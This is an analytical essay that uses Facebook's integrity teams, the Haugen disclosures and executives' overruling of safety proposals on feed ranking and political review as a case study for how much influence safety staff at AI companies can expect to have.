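# Facebook's integrity teams and the 2021 Haugen disclosures as a comparison for AI lab safety staff

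## Facebook's integrity teams, the 2021 disclosures and the question for AI labs

Facebook's integrity teams were researchers, engineers and product managers employed to reduce harm from its platforms, such as the spread of misinformation, hate speech and fake accounts. Outsiders knew little about how these teams worked until 2021, when Frances Haugen, a product manager who had worked on one of them, copied internal documents and took them to Congress, a financial regulator and the press. According to Poynter, the documents ran to tens of thousands of pages. Many of them describe cases in which staff found a harm and proposed a change to the product, and someone senior refused the change, scaled it back or later undid it.

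The companies that build the most capable AI systems employ safety staff to find or reduce the harm their models may do. Outsiders cannot easily judge how much these staff can expect to achieve, because most of what they propose never becomes public. Facebook (which renamed itself Meta in October 2021) offers something closer to a track record. It ran large teams of this kind for years while it was very profitable, and much of the internal paperwork later became public.

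### The integrity organisation

Facebook built up its integrity work after the US presidential election of November 2016. In a conversation that Hendrix (2022) published as *Facebook Whistleblower Frances Haugen and WSJ Reporter Jeff Horwitz Reflect*, Haugen recalled that within days of the vote, people were pointing to operators in Macedonia who spread false stories for money. She said she had already noticed features of Facebook that seemed to help such stories spread. One was a row of suggested posts that appeared when a user liked something, so liking an election story could bring up a false report that the Pope had endorsed Donald Trump. The company then created, or at least greatly enlarged (it is unclear from Haugen's account which), the Civic Integrity team, which dealt with elections and political harm.

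Samidh Chakrabarti led that team. It had roughly 300 people by December 2020, when the company broke it up and moved its members into a larger organisation called Central Integrity, according to The Information's *Facebook Splits Up Unit At Center of Contested Election Decisions* (2020). Facebook (2021) counted 10,000 people working on safety and security in 2016 and 40,000 in 2021, but the 40,000 included outside contractors who moderate content, as Arise News noted in *Facebook Spent $13bn on Safety And Security Since 2016*. Chakrabarti's team, which studied political harm and designed remedies for it, was less than one per cent of the size of the 2021 total.

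The House January 6th Committee's *Continued Interview of Frances Haugen* (2021) gives the fullest description of how Civic Integrity worked internally. A reorganisation in February 2020 sorted the team into three "pillars", groups of smaller teams that might share a manager or a weekly meeting. One pillar worked on particular problems. Another ran the war rooms that Facebook opened for big elections and other emergencies. The third held shared tools: software for spotting accounts that acted together, classifiers for hate speech and for posts that might keep people from voting, and data feeds identifying politicians around the world.

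Guy Rosen, the vice president of integrity, oversaw the integrity teams. Haugen believed he had come from the growth side of the company, but told the investigators to check. Facebook also had teams that ran the products and worked to increase their use, and a public policy team under Joel Kaplan that handled government relations and reviewed content rules and product changes. Integrity teams had to request hours in advance from a shared pool of operations staff, many of them contractors, without knowing whether they would get them. Haugen also said she had heard in a meeting that Civic Integrity's budget came out of the money set aside for antitrust, because executives feared that a badly handled 2020 election could lead to a break-up of the company. She had no document to support this, so it is best treated as office talk.

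### How a proposal reached a decision

Nobody has published a formal chart of the process, but Haugen described most of the steps in her testimony. One proposal about Facebook groups illustrates them.

A research document from August 2020 described a lag between a group's creation and the point when Facebook's systems could determine whether it was safe. Haugen put the lag at about two weeks. If the company took down a violent group, the same administrators could open another under the same name, and the systems would treat it as new. Haugen recalled that a single account could invite about 2,200 people a day, or about 30,000 during the lag. Invited people could receive the group's posts for 30 days without accepting.

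Facebook would normally test a remedy in experiments. Haugen told the British parliament's Joint Committee on the Draft Online Safety Bill that the company ran many of these at once, almost continuously, on small slices of its data, and used the results to weigh harm against growth (*Consideration of government's draft Online Safety Bill*, 2021). This is a sensible way to run a product, but it also means that decision-makers saw a safety proposal alongside its measured effect on growth, which the rest of the company cared about most.

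The next step was the Civic Integrity launch review, a meeting of about two hours every Thursday that also covered unfinished projects. Haugen was present when the finding about groups came up. She told the House January 6th Committee that aggressive action was judged infeasible because it would slightly slow the growth of groups. Facebook wanted new groups to gain members quickly in their first few days so that the people who started them would keep going. A reporter later told Haugen that the company had done something about the problem, but she did not know what.

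Tom Cunningham, a Facebook data scientist, wrote in December 2020 that the public policy team usually reviewed changes to the algorithms and commonly vetoed those that would hurt politically sensitive figures. Senior executives, sometimes including chief executive Mark Zuckerberg, made the final decision on whether certain prominent posts broke the rules.

In this comparison with AI companies, staff are *overruled* when someone with authority over the product refuses, weakens or reverses one of their specific safety proposals or objections. An understaffed team or a researcher whose paper nobody reads has a grievance, but has not been overruled. By this definition, Haugen was not overruled when she complained repeatedly that critical teams had too few staff and was told that Facebook did unimaginable things with few resources.

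The groups proposal is a borderline case. Haugen did not say who made the decision, and the meeting was Civic Integrity's own. The staff were overruled if someone responsible for groups refused the change, but not if Civic Integrity's managers dropped it because they expected a refusal. The proposal failed either way. A count of overrulings therefore probably understates how much growth shaped what integrity teams did, since it misses whatever they gave up on in advance.

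Some proposals succeeded. In October 2019 Facebook found a Russian operation that was sending tailored misinformation to police officers, environmental activists, gay activists and African-American activists. Haugen said the company had known about this type of targeting for about four years, but no one was working on it. She helped design a system that sorted users into unnamed communities according to the groups and pages they used, so that analysts could see which communities received the most misinformation. She got approval to build it, and other teams later applied it to hate speech and voter suppression. Unlike the groups proposal, her system measured harm without reducing growth, but two cases are too few to establish a general rule.

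### Haugen and her central claim

Haugen had been a product manager since 2006 and had worked at Google, Yelp and Pinterest, mostly on search and recommendation algorithms, before she joined Facebook in 2019. In *Statement of Frances Haugen*, her opening testimony to a Senate subcommittee, Haugen (2021) explained that she joined because someone close to her had become radicalised online. She started as the lead product manager for civic misinformation and later moved to counter-espionage. She left in May 2021 and revealed her identity on television that October.

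Haugen took many kinds of documents. Some were research studies, including a series in which staff opened test accounts with no friends, clicked on whatever Facebook suggested and recorded where it led. An account called Carol received a recommendation for QAnon, the conspiracy movement, in less than a week. Haugen also took a long post-mortem on the "Stop the Steal" groups that disputed the 2020 election, reorganisation notices, team roadmaps, training agendas for the war rooms, weekly notes, a proposal to change the limits on group invitations, feedback from Zuckerberg on proposed changes, and memos in which employees described what they thought had gone wrong. Much of the material came from parts of the company where she had never worked.

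That affects how to read her testimony. When investigators took her through the papers, she was sometimes reading one properly for the first time. When they asked whether an episode in Cunningham's memo had happened, she tended to answer that she would not be surprised. She is a direct witness to the launch review, but mostly a well-informed reader of other people's documents about executives' decisions on individual politicians.

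Haugen's central claim, in *Written Testimony of Frances Haugen* for a House subcommittee, was that Facebook kept facing conflicts between its profits and the public's safety, and that "Management consistently resolved those conflicts in favor of its own profits" (Haugen, 2021). She did not accuse anyone of wanting the harm, and she told the Joint Committee on the Draft Online Safety Bill that Facebook never set out to favour divisive content but did so as a side effect of other choices. Her complaint was that the company knew of remedies and would not pay for them, though she thought they would cost little, such as one per cent of revenue if sessions became one per cent shorter. She told House investigators that misinformation could be cut by 20 to 70 per cent for a single-digit loss of profit. The range is so wide that it can only be a rough impression, and the true trade-off presumably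 differed from one measure to the next.

### The company's answer

Zuckerberg replied within a day of Haugen's Senate appearance. He wrote in a post that the idea that Facebook put profit over safety was "just not true" (Milmo, 2021, *Mark Zuckerberg hits back at Facebook whistleblower claims*). He called it illogical to suppose that a company that depends on advertising would push angry content for money. He also asked why a company that wanted to ignore research would have set up an industry-leading research programme (ABC News, 2021).

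The company had published a fuller defence two weeks earlier, while the Wall Street Journal was running its first stories from the documents. In *Our Progress Addressing Challenges and Innovating Responsibly* (2021), Facebook admitted that it used to deal with safety too late, after an abuse had already occurred. Now, it wrote, safety teams sat inside product teams, and new products had to pass an Integrity Review. It gave its spending on safety and security since 2016 as more than $13 billion. (Haugen told the British committee $14 billion *a year*, which is several times what the company's total implies.)

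The most technical part of the dispute was over how much hate speech Facebook caught. Facebook had reported that its software found over 97 per cent of the hate speech it removed before any user complained. Haugen said the company caught 3 to 5 per cent of all hate speech on the platform. Both figures can be right, because the first is a share of what Facebook removed and the second is a share of everything posted. Suppose users post 1,000 hateful messages and Facebook removes 40, including 39 that its software found before anyone complained. The company can truthfully report a rate of 97.5 per cent while 960 of the messages stay up.

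Rosen (2021), in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook*, granted that the 97 per cent figure does not show what the company misses. He asked critics to look at prevalence, the share of all content views that are of hate speech. In October 2021 it was about 5 views in every 10,000, down by almost half in three quarters. The following month, Meta reported 3 in 10,000 in its *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Third Quarter 2021* (2021). Rosen had a good reason to prefer this measure, because Facebook often demoted posts, showing them to fewer people without removing them, and a count of removals does not capture that.

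Prevalence is an average, though, so it can be low even when some people see far more harmful content than most. Haugen worried about those people. One internal study that she gave the House January 6th Committee used the community-sorting system she had helped design. It found that borderline hateful content was at least 200 times as common in the worst-affected communities as in the least affected.

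Even if every figure in the company's defence is accurate, the figures don't quite answer Haugen's claim, which was about what happened when a particular safety measure would have reduced growth. Headcount, spending and prevalence measure effort and overall results. A company could hire 40,000 people, halve the hate speech its users see, and still reject every proposal that made sessions one per cent shorter. Haugen's word "consistently" is also hard to support, because it describes a rate, and leaked documents probably over-represent the disputes that staff lost. Settling much of this would require examining the individual decisions.

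### Who had the last word

Zuckerberg could in principle have the final say on every such decision. In October 2021 he held almost 58 per cent of the shareholder votes through a special class of shares, according to S&P Global (2021). Proposals to strengthen investor oversight failed in 2017, 2019, 2020 and 2021, although large institutions such as Vanguard backed them. Zuckerberg's share of the vote has since risen to about 61 per cent, according to ICCR (2026), a coalition of investors. The board still opposes ending this share structure, and argued in Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026) that the structure lets managers concentrate on the long term.

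Shareholders could not outvote Zuckerberg, so integrity staff had no one inside the company to appeal to above him. His position also meant that he could have accepted lower growth for the sake of safety without fear of losing his job, unlike most chief executives.

### The inside-influence theory

The inside-influence theory is the claim that people worried about AI do more good by working inside the leading companies than by staying out. It depends on a guess that the company will build its products anyway and that whoever takes the job instead will probably care less about the danger. It also depends on the person inside being able to change what the company does. If they can't, they have given the company their skill and some of their reputation and gained little in return.

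Facebook's integrity staff faced the same choice. In a conversation that Hendrix published, Haugen told the audience that her colleagues felt badly torn. They had learned of problems that might lead to deaths, but they also thought, in almost the same words as the replacement argument, "If I leave the company there'll be one less good person working on this."

The Facebook record is mainly evidence about whether insiders can change what a company does. It contains specific proposals, often with the reasons for refusing them, so it gives some idea of which kinds of proposal got through. It is much weaker evidence about replacement, since no one can rerun those years with fewer people on the integrity teams. A long list of overruled proposals would not refute the theory by itself. On a service with billions of users, one adopted measure might outweigh a great many refused ones, and a fair test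 would also have to account for what the same people could have done from outside.

Haugen tried both working inside Facebook and going to the press. She stayed for about two years, and first contacted a reporter on the day the company dissolved its Civic Integrity team, because she had concluded that the people still inside needed help from outside.

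## Ranking posts for engagement, 2018 to 2020

One of the best-documented disputes between Facebook's integrity staff and Zuckerberg concerned the News Feed, the page of posts people see when they open Facebook. In *Bringing People Closer Together*, Mosseri (2018), then head of the feed, announced that Facebook would begin to favour posts likely to start conversations between friends and relatives. Zuckerberg described the change as a sacrifice. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook but to benefit more from that time, because research suggested that passively watching videos was worse for well-being than talking to other people.

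Facebook also had a commercial reason for the change. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, reported from internal memos that likes, comments and reshares had fallen throughout 2017, and that people had been posting less about their own lives for years. Staff feared that users might eventually leave. According to a CNN report carried by the television station KVIA, the company quickly planned the change in December 2017 and launched it early the next year.

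The two motives were compatible, since a feed with more conversation between friends might have been good for both users and the business. The hard part was measuring which conversations were meaningful.

### How the score worked

Facebook called its measure for ranking posts *meaningful social interactions*, or MSI. Hagey and Horwitz published the points it gave each type of interaction. A like earned one point. An emoji reaction, a reshare without added text or a reply to an invitation earned five. A significant comment, a message, an RSVP or a reshare with text earned 30. Facebook then applied multipliers that depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

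Suppose someone posts a photograph of a new puppy and gets 200 likes, 10 "love" reactions and 2 significant comments. Leaving out the multipliers, the post scores 200 + 50 + 60 = 310 points. Someone else posts an insulting generalisation about immigrants and gets 20 likes, 40 "angry" reactions, 50 significant comments from people arguing with each other, and 10 reshares with text from people who want to denounce it. The published weights are the same for furious and kind comments, so this post scores 20 + 200 + 1,500 + 300 = 2,020 points. That is more than six times the first post's score, although the second post had only 120 responses to the first one's 212 and many of the people responding hated it.

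Facebook has to order the feed before users respond to it, so its software predicted how each user would respond to each post and ranked posts partly on those predictions. *Downstream MSI* was the part of a post's ranking that came from the engagement it was predicted to get after being reshared. Suppose two posts are equally likely to interest a user called Ben, but the software predicts that he will reshare the second one and that his friends, and their friends, will then argue about it. Ben sees the second post higher in his feed.

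Favouring reshared posts was a poor choice. Hagey and Horwitz reported that Facebook's own researchers wrote, "Misinformation, toxicity, and violent content are inordinately prevalent among reshares".

### What publishers, parties and staff noticed

The change achieved some of what Facebook wanted. In tests from August 2018, people spent less time on the platform, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but the fall in comments slowed and the number of people using Facebook each day mostly improved. Users also found posts from people close to them more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. However, in repeated surveys that summer, Facebook's data scientists found that many users thought their feeds had become worse.

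In the autumn of 2018, Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed a senior Facebook official to complain that his staff felt pressure to make bad content while their posts about animals and self-care struggled. He cited a BuzzFeed post about things that almost all white people are guilty of saying. It had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, and many of the commenters were attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. If every comment had been classed as significant, the comments alone would have counted as much as 480,000 likes. Peretti was not neutral, because BuzzFeed had lost traffic after the change, but Facebook's data scientists took him seriously enough to cite his email in a memo about "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news.

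A Washington Post article reprinted by Stars and Stripes (2021) describes an April 2019 report by a Facebook team on a research trip to the European Union. Politicians there had told the team that the new ranking changed politics "for the worse", and Polish parties had described a "social civil war" online. One Polish party's social media managers estimated that the algorithm had shifted their posts from 50 to 80 per cent negative. Spanish parties had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. They said they tried to avoid such attacks but ended up using what worked. The researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India.

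The parties had something to gain from this testimony, since a party that has turned nasty may like to blame Facebook for it. But they were admitting to conduct that made them look bad, and parties in quite different countries gave the same explanation. That explanation is also what one would expect from the points formula.

Figures from outside Facebook are suggestive at best. The security firm Constella Intelligence found that insults and threats on Spanish public pages about politics rose by 43 per cent in the 15 months after clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017, but the clashes could explain much of the rise. In the United States, researchers found that shares of local Republican parties' posts had doubled relative to those of local Democratic parties by the first half of 2019, although the Democrats posted more. They thought the ranking change might be responsible but said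 it was difficult to be sure, according to Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say*.

Facebook publicly denied that a ranking change had caused the world's divisions. A spokesperson told Fox Business that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before social media existed (*Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*). That is true, but it does not contradict the staff's narrower claim that the ranking gave publishers and parties a reason to be angrier than they would otherwise have been.

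### The test accounts

Staff had further evidence from test accounts, including one called Carol. In 2019, for a study titled "Carol's Journey to QAnon", researchers set up accounts that followed a few verified or high-quality conservative pages, such as those of Fox News and Donald and Melania Trump. Within a day, the suggested pages had turned towards polarising content, according to VICE's *Facebook Knew It Was Fueling QAnon*.

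Carol received an explicit QAnon recommendation in under a week. An investigator for the House January 6th Committee, reading from the study, said that implicit QAnon content had come earlier. That may be why The Daily Beast's *Facebook Fed Its Own Researchers QAnon Garbage*, which relied on NBC's reporting, put the first signs of QAnon at two days.

Haugen described three related studies to the committee. An account in India that showed an interest in the Hindu nationalist party BJP was led to content about ethnic violence. A "Karen" account tested how quickly someone with centre-left interests would be shown radical material. Another team used the same method to check rumours that an interest in healthy eating led to content about anorexia. The results therefore could not be explained by something peculiar to American conservatives.

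The accounts mostly tested suggestions of groups and pages, which are separate from the order of posts in the feed. Haugen connected the two by saying that Facebook judged a group's quality much as it ranked posts, by how much engagement it produced. She expected the pattern to continue for as long as MSI and downstream MSI were central to ranking. She also pointed out that some of the groups suggested in the Carol study had administrators who had already lost other groups for coordinated deception. This is harder to excuse as an accident of optimisation, because Facebook held information it could have used to leave those groups out.

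These studies show what the system offered to someone who clicked on whatever it suggested. Real people are choosier, and their friends' posts fill up the feed, so nobody can work out from Carol's account how many users ended up in extreme groups.

### What Zuckerberg refused in April 2020

Staff had proposed remedies by then. In April 2019 a data scientist suggested reducing the spread of "deep reshares", posts that reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original poster. Others later focused on downstream MSI. In early tests, less false content spread when Facebook reduced the role of downstream MSI for health posts and civic posts, the latter being roughly those about politics and public affairs. Facebook made that change in the spring of 2020, and was also making similar changes in a few countries, including Ethiopia and Myanmar.

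The integrity team wanted to extend the change beyond civic and health posts. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, briefed Zuckerberg on this and other proposals in April 2020. In a memo to colleagues afterwards, which Hagey and Horwitz quoted, she wrote that Zuckerberg did not think Facebook could "go broad" with the change. He was open to testing, she wrote, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

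*Social Media & the January 6th Attack on the U.S. Capitol*, a draft report by staff of the House January 6th Committee, probably describes the same meeting. According to the draft, Zuckerberg met a task force that month to discuss "soft actions", meaning measures short of removal. One was a demotion whose strength depended on how likely a post was to break the rules. The key sentence is missing a verb, but it seems to mean that Zuckerberg at first limited the strength of this demotion because of its effect on MSI. He later allowed it at full strength, but only for emergencies.

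Zuckerberg therefore overruled the integrity team on the wider use of both measures, after the company had accepted a narrow version of one. The case is unusually clear because someone who was there recorded the decision-maker and his reason in a memo at the time, although the memo is her summary and not a transcript. It is unclear how large a "material" loss of MSI would have been.

The condition was hard to meet. Inflammatory posts were a problem partly because they drew so many comments and reshares, which were what MSI counted. A fix that stopped such posts from spreading would usually lower MSI, and the more harmful engagement it prevented, the worse it would score on the measure used to judge it. A fix could pass easily if it did very little, or if users replaced the lost arguments with some other activity.

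Limiting the change to civic and health posts also left gaps, because it relied on a classifier, a program that sorts posts into categories, to recognise them. Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an undated internal post, explains that the civic classifier missed a lot in many of the countries where staff feared violence. The team therefore planned to test removing the downstream share prediction for *all* posts there. It would compare this with slowing posts that were moving quickly from reshare to reshare, and with demoting posts at least two reshares from their source. The test was to last a month in most of the highest-risk countries outside the United States, with 3 per cent in the test conditions and 1 per cent as a control.

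None of the three measures required software to judge what a post said. The team thought this made them "more defensible" and useful in languages where Facebook had few fact-checkers and weak classifiers. Staff reported that demoting distant reshares had already reduced inflammatory content in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia. Facebook was evidently willing to use such tools where it feared violence, but the team described them as designed for crises and planned to track their effect on both MSI and inflammatory posts.

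In August 2021, well over a year after the meeting with Zuckerberg, Facebook announced that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political content. Lars Backstrom, the vice president of engineering who oversaw ranking, told the Journal the company had concluded that the drawbacks of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits for sensitive subjects such as politics. His general defence was that people will exploit any system built to optimise something, and that Facebook had an integrity team to find and reduce those problems. That fairly describes the purpose of such a team, but in April 2020 the team had found a problem and Zuckerberg had refused to apply its remedy widely.

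### The angry reaction

Another change to the score went through slowly, but with less apparent resistance from senior leadership. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reports that from 2017 Facebook had counted an emoji reaction as five likes. The same weight applied to "love", "haha", "wow" and "sad", although the headline makes it sound as if Facebook had singled out anger. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* makes this objection. The company reasoned that someone who picks an emoji has probably been moved more than someone who presses "like".

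One staff member warned early on that the extra weight on reactions could fill feeds with more controversial posts than agreeable ones and let in spam and clickbait. A colleague replied that this was possible. In 2018 Facebook cut the weight of an angry reaction to that of four likes. The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight* recounts that by 2019 the company's data scientists had found that posts that attracted angry reactions were more likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. Facebook eventually reduced the angry reaction's weight to zero.

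Users then saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and their activity on Facebook did not fall, according to Nieman Lab (2021). The change did the company no measurable harm, yet it came several years after the first warning. A conflict between safety and engagement therefore can't fully explain the delay. Some of it may have come from ordinary slowness, or from a habit of assuming that such a conflict existed.

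### Demotion by probability

In April 2020, Zuckerberg limited the demotion of posts that might break Facebook's rules, and executives had a serious argument for the limit. Software estimates the probability that a post breaks a rule, and the feed demotes the post by the same percentage, so a post with a 10 per cent chance of being hate speech is demoted by 10 per cent. *Social Media & the January 6th Attack on the U.S. Capitol* quotes a Facebook employee who called this "the most meaningful lever we've found to reduce hate speech prevalence".

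The reason involves two measures of the software's performance. *Precision* is the share of flagged posts that are hate speech, and *recall* is the share of all hate speech on the platform that the software flags. If Facebook requires more certainty before flagging a post, precision generally rises and recall falls.

In a September 2020 email thread, an employee wrote that Facebook acted automatically only at 95 per cent precision, which caught about 1 per cent of hate speech. To catch even 10 per cent, it would have had to accept a precision below 25 per cent. The table applies these figures to an imagined platform with one million hateful posts, using exactly 25 per cent as the lower precision.

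| | Strict setting | Looser setting |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 95% | 25% |
| Recall | 1% | 10% |
| Hateful posts flagged | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Other posts wrongly flagged | about 530 | 300,000 |
| Hateful posts missed | 990,000 | 900,000 |

The real precision would have been below 25 per cent, so more than 300,000 posts would have been wrongly flagged. The looser setting catches ten times as much hate speech as the strict one but makes more than 500 times as many mistakes.

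This is the executives' best reason for caution. Many of the 300,000 posts would presumably be heated but legitimate arguments, jokes, or complaints by people quoting abuse that they had received. No company should delete all of those to catch another 90,000 hateful posts, and anyone who thinks that Facebook had too much power over public debate ought to be especially worried by the idea. (The public policy team had separate objections, on political grounds.)

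The staff replied that they were proposing to demote posts, not delete them. A post wrongly demoted by 20 per cent would keep most of its audience, whereas wrongly removing it would take away all of it. The employee who supplied the figures argued that this made it reasonable to act at low precision, and that demotion could reach up to 20 times as much hate speech as removals and other hard penalties did.

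That reply is strong but incomplete, because demotion also does less to limit hate speech. About 23 per cent of the extra posts flagged at the looser setting are hateful. Suppose that the software gives each post a 23 per cent probability of being hateful and that all the posts get the same number of views. If Facebook removed them, legitimate posters would lose the views of about 299,000 posts. If it demoted them by 23 per cent, legitimate posters would lose the equivalent of about 69,000 posts' views, but the hateful posts would also lose only 23 per cent of their views, the equivalent of removing about 21,000 of them. Demotion makes each mistake much smaller, but legitimate speech in this batch still loses more than three views for every one that hate speech loses. The figure of 20 times also overstates the gain, because it counts a post as caught however slightly Facebook demotes it.

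Some independent evidence suggests that demotion works. *Measuring the effect of Facebook's downranking interventions against groups and websites*, a peer-reviewed study, found that engagement per post fell significantly after a group or website had published two or more links that fact-checkers rated false. That penalty was for repeated misinformation, however, not probable hate speech. Demotion may also have the least effect on the highest-scoring posts, where it matters most. Post scores had no upper limit, according to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, a digest of the Washington Post's reporting, so these posts could be penalized and still rank nearly as high.

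Removing posts can backfire even when it isn't a mistake. Nathaniel Gleicher, Facebook's head of security policy, told the committee's staff that when the company systematically removes posts by people who sincerely believe them, feeling censored strengthens their belief. A draft academic paper that the committee received found that bans in January 2021 drove users to alternative platforms, particularly Gab, where hate speech then increased. Demotion is less likely to provoke people in this way, partly because they may not notice it, but they can't easily appeal a penalty they don't know about. *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues, lists by title two internal documents about whether to be more open with users about demotions.

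An executive could reasonably have weighed all this and chosen a weaker demotion, but the committee's staff attribute Zuckerberg's limit to the effect on MSI and do not mention wrongly flagged posts. When the idea came up again in the September thread, John Hegeman, the head of News Feed, wrote that he would support it, but that it would mean "relitigating a prior decision" and a different answer was not very likely. In December 2020 Facebook made a narrower version permanent, a 50 per cent demotion for posts that its software rated at least 70 per cent likely to be hate speech.

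## The public policy team's power over integrity decisions

Integrity staff also lost disputes that had little to do with engagement. The public policy team reviewed their proposals for political risk and often blocked changes that would have angered politicians or the publishers who supported them.

Joel Kaplan, a former deputy chief of staff in George W. Bush's White House, became head of the team in 2014. Benjamin Wofford, who profiled Kaplan for Wired, said in an interview that Kaplan's power grew almost overnight after Donald Trump won the 2016 election (Hendrix, 2022, *One Man's Outsized Influence on Facebook- and the World*). Facebook had faced accusations that year of suppressing conservative news. An internal review did not support the accusations, but they had already hurt the company's reputation among conservatives.

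Kaplan was responsible both for relations with governments and for the rules on what users could post. Fishman, who was in charge of the rules on terrorist and hate groups, recalled to the House January 6th Committee that his most formal title was director of public policy (*Interview of Brian Fishman*, 2022). Wofford relayed a comparison with an oil company where the people who set regional petrol prices report to the same boss as those who lobby Congress. Before a difficult vote, petrol might get cheaper in a few wavering congressmen's districts.

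### Review for political risk

After the 2016 election, integrity staff had to take ranking changes through a review nicknamed "Eat Your Veggies". Horwitz and Seetharaman (2020), in *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive*, reported that every significant change needed approval from engineering managers and from the public policy, legal, marketing and public relations departments. If they could not agree, the dispute went to Zuckerberg. Lindsey Shepard, who helped set up the process, said it arose from a reasonable concern that overzealous engineers might let their politics influence the platform. Rosen (2020), in *Investments to Fight Polarization*, attributed it instead to critics' complaints that technology companies did too little to anticipate unintended uses of their products. These reasons would justify a review, but they do not explain why the people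 who dealt with politicians should have so much power in it.

According to *Social Media & the January 6th Attack on the U.S. Capitol*, public policy staff judged changes for "defensibility" and "legitimacy", which concerned public relations and political risk. They also had final approval over Civic Integrity's work.

Wofford's account of India's 2019 election suggests what "defensible" could mean in practice. Facebook had automated systems for catching domestic networks that spread political spam or hid their coordination, and in India these caught more accounts supporting the ruling party, the BJP. A few days before voting began, Facebook stopped enforcing its rules against both practices worldwide, without telling the public. It resumed enforcing one rule after about three months and the other after about six. Staff then tested the systems on American data and found that they flagged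 more right-leaning publishers there too.

When enforcement resumed, Facebook acted against domestic coordination only if a network already had a record of serious offences, such as incitement or terrorism. One source told Wofford that this standard would be "ultra defensible" if Congress or the press asked why Facebook had taken an account down. A person familiar with Civic Integrity's work asked who would find it defensible, since users in Bangladesh had lost a protection to make one American party happier. Wofford's sources are mostly anonymous, so this account is less reliable than the memo recording Zuckerberg's refusal in April 2020.

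There is written evidence for a smaller case. In July 2020 someone vetoed a set of changes to group recommendations that would have noticeably reduced some political publishers' audience. *Political Influences on Content Policy*, a memo Tom Cunningham wrote at Facebook that December, quotes the reason, which was that the drop would probably lead to "accusations of shadow-banning and/or FB bias against certain political entities" during the election. (Shadow-banning means secretly limiting how many people see someone's posts.) The quoted passage is about how publishers would react, and does not suggest that the changes were inaccurate or unfair.

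### Common Ground

The largest project to run into the review was Common Ground, an attempt to reduce polarisation. A task force worked on it in 2017 and 2018 with the support of Chris Cox, the chief product officer. Facebook had reason to think that its own software contributed to the problem. A company researcher had said in a 2016 presentation that 64 per cent of all joins to extremist groups were due to Facebook's recommendation tools.

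The task force decided to target the vilification of opponents, not to change anyone's beliefs or stop people from arguing. It proposed letting moderators move an argument, such as a fight about vaccines in a parenting group, to a temporary subgroup. It also proposed recommending a wider range of groups than people would normally come across. Politics was not the only obstacle, since the team warned in mid-2018 that some of its ideas were "antigrowth" and would require Facebook to take a moral stance.

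Kaplan called efforts of this kind "paternalistic", according to people who heard him. He also objected that some changes would mostly affect conservatives. Facebook's researchers had found more accounts and publishers on the American far right than on the far left, so even a measure against clickbait headlines reduced conservative content more.

Conservatives at Facebook told Wofford that Common Ground was a well-meant idea from progressive engineers who had not noticed that Republicans now controlled Congress and the White House. People on the project rejected that description. Several of them were former students of Jonathan Haidt, a psychologist who often criticises the left. One very progressive employee objected that Common Ground would have raised up Martin Luther King at the expense of Malcolm X. This seems a better objection than the charge of left-wing bias, because a feed that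 rewards civility disadvantages movements that have reason to be strident.

Negative reviews from the public policy team ended a system for classifying "hyperpolarized" content. The Eat Your Veggies process also blocked a proposal to suppress political clickbait more than other clickbait. That decision is easier to defend, because the proposal singled out politics. Some measures survived, including penalties for publishers that repeatedly shared false news. In September 2018, managers told the News Feed team that priorities were moving "away from societal good to individual value". Cox left some months later, after a disagreement about encrypted messaging, and Common Ground disbanded.

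Rosen replied that the Journal had picked out "a couple of isolated initiatives we decided against" and ignored dozens of changes that the research had informed. He may well be right about the number, but it doesn't show whether Facebook made the most important changes.

### What "sparing sharing" limited

Carlos Gomez Uribe, who had run Netflix's recommendation system, joined Facebook in January 2017 to lead the feed's integrity team. He wanted to reduce the influence of hyperactive users. Under Facebook's engagement measures, someone who reacted to 1,500 posts had far more effect on what spread than someone who reacted to 15. The hyperactive accounts were also much more partisan than average, and some were active for 20 hours a day, which suggested bots or people working in shifts.

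Uribe's team called its remedy "sparing sharing". Horwitz and Seetharaman described it as reducing the spread of content that hyperactive users disproportionately favoured. The committee staff's draft, which relied on a conversation with Cunningham, instead described a penalty on posts from users who frequently shared misinformation. The first measure would need no judgement about truth, so it would also affect a true story if hyperactive users liked it enough, while the second depends on fact-checkers.

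The Journal's version is probably right about the original proposal. It fits the purpose Uribe's team gave for the measure, and Uribe confirmed that he had argued for Sparing Sharing. It also fits Kaplan's objection. According to people familiar with his comments, Kaplan asked what would happen to a Girl Scout troop that shared prolifically to sell cookies, a concern that fits a limit on frequent sharing better than a penalty for misinformation. Kaplan later said he did not remember the example but had worried about publishers with enthusiastic followings. The committee's staff may have confused the measure with a separate demotion for people who repeatedly shared false posts, or engineers may have reused the name.

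Zuckerberg heard both sides in a short meeting and told the team to go ahead but cut the weighting by 80 per cent, so a measure that would have halved a post's reach would have reduced it by only about 10 per cent. He also asked them not to bring him something like that again. By the definition used here, he overruled the team, even though he formally approved the measure. Uribe left within the year, frustrated by executives' narrow focus on American politics. He said his proposals did affect American conservatives more, but the opposite was true in other countries.

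### Removing strikes from political accounts

On paper, Facebook paid less attention to political consequences when it designed its fact-checking programme. Outside fact-checkers rated posts, and an account got a strike when they rated one of its posts false. An account with enough strikes became a "repeat offender", and Facebook showed its posts to fewer people. Facebook openly exempted politicians, and it kept the power to classify a claim as opinion or to remove an account's repeat-offender status.

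In the summer of 2020 Dmitry Borodaenko, a data scientist at Facebook, found a document listing more than thirty strikes that the system had referred to the public policy team. According to the committee staff's draft, the team removed them, and Kaplan once personally intervened for the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. Almost all the accounts listed in the draft were right of centre. Cunningham described a similar pattern in the team's requests from early that year. In one, the team warned that a partner was "extremely sensitive" and willing to complain publicly about anti-conservative bias.

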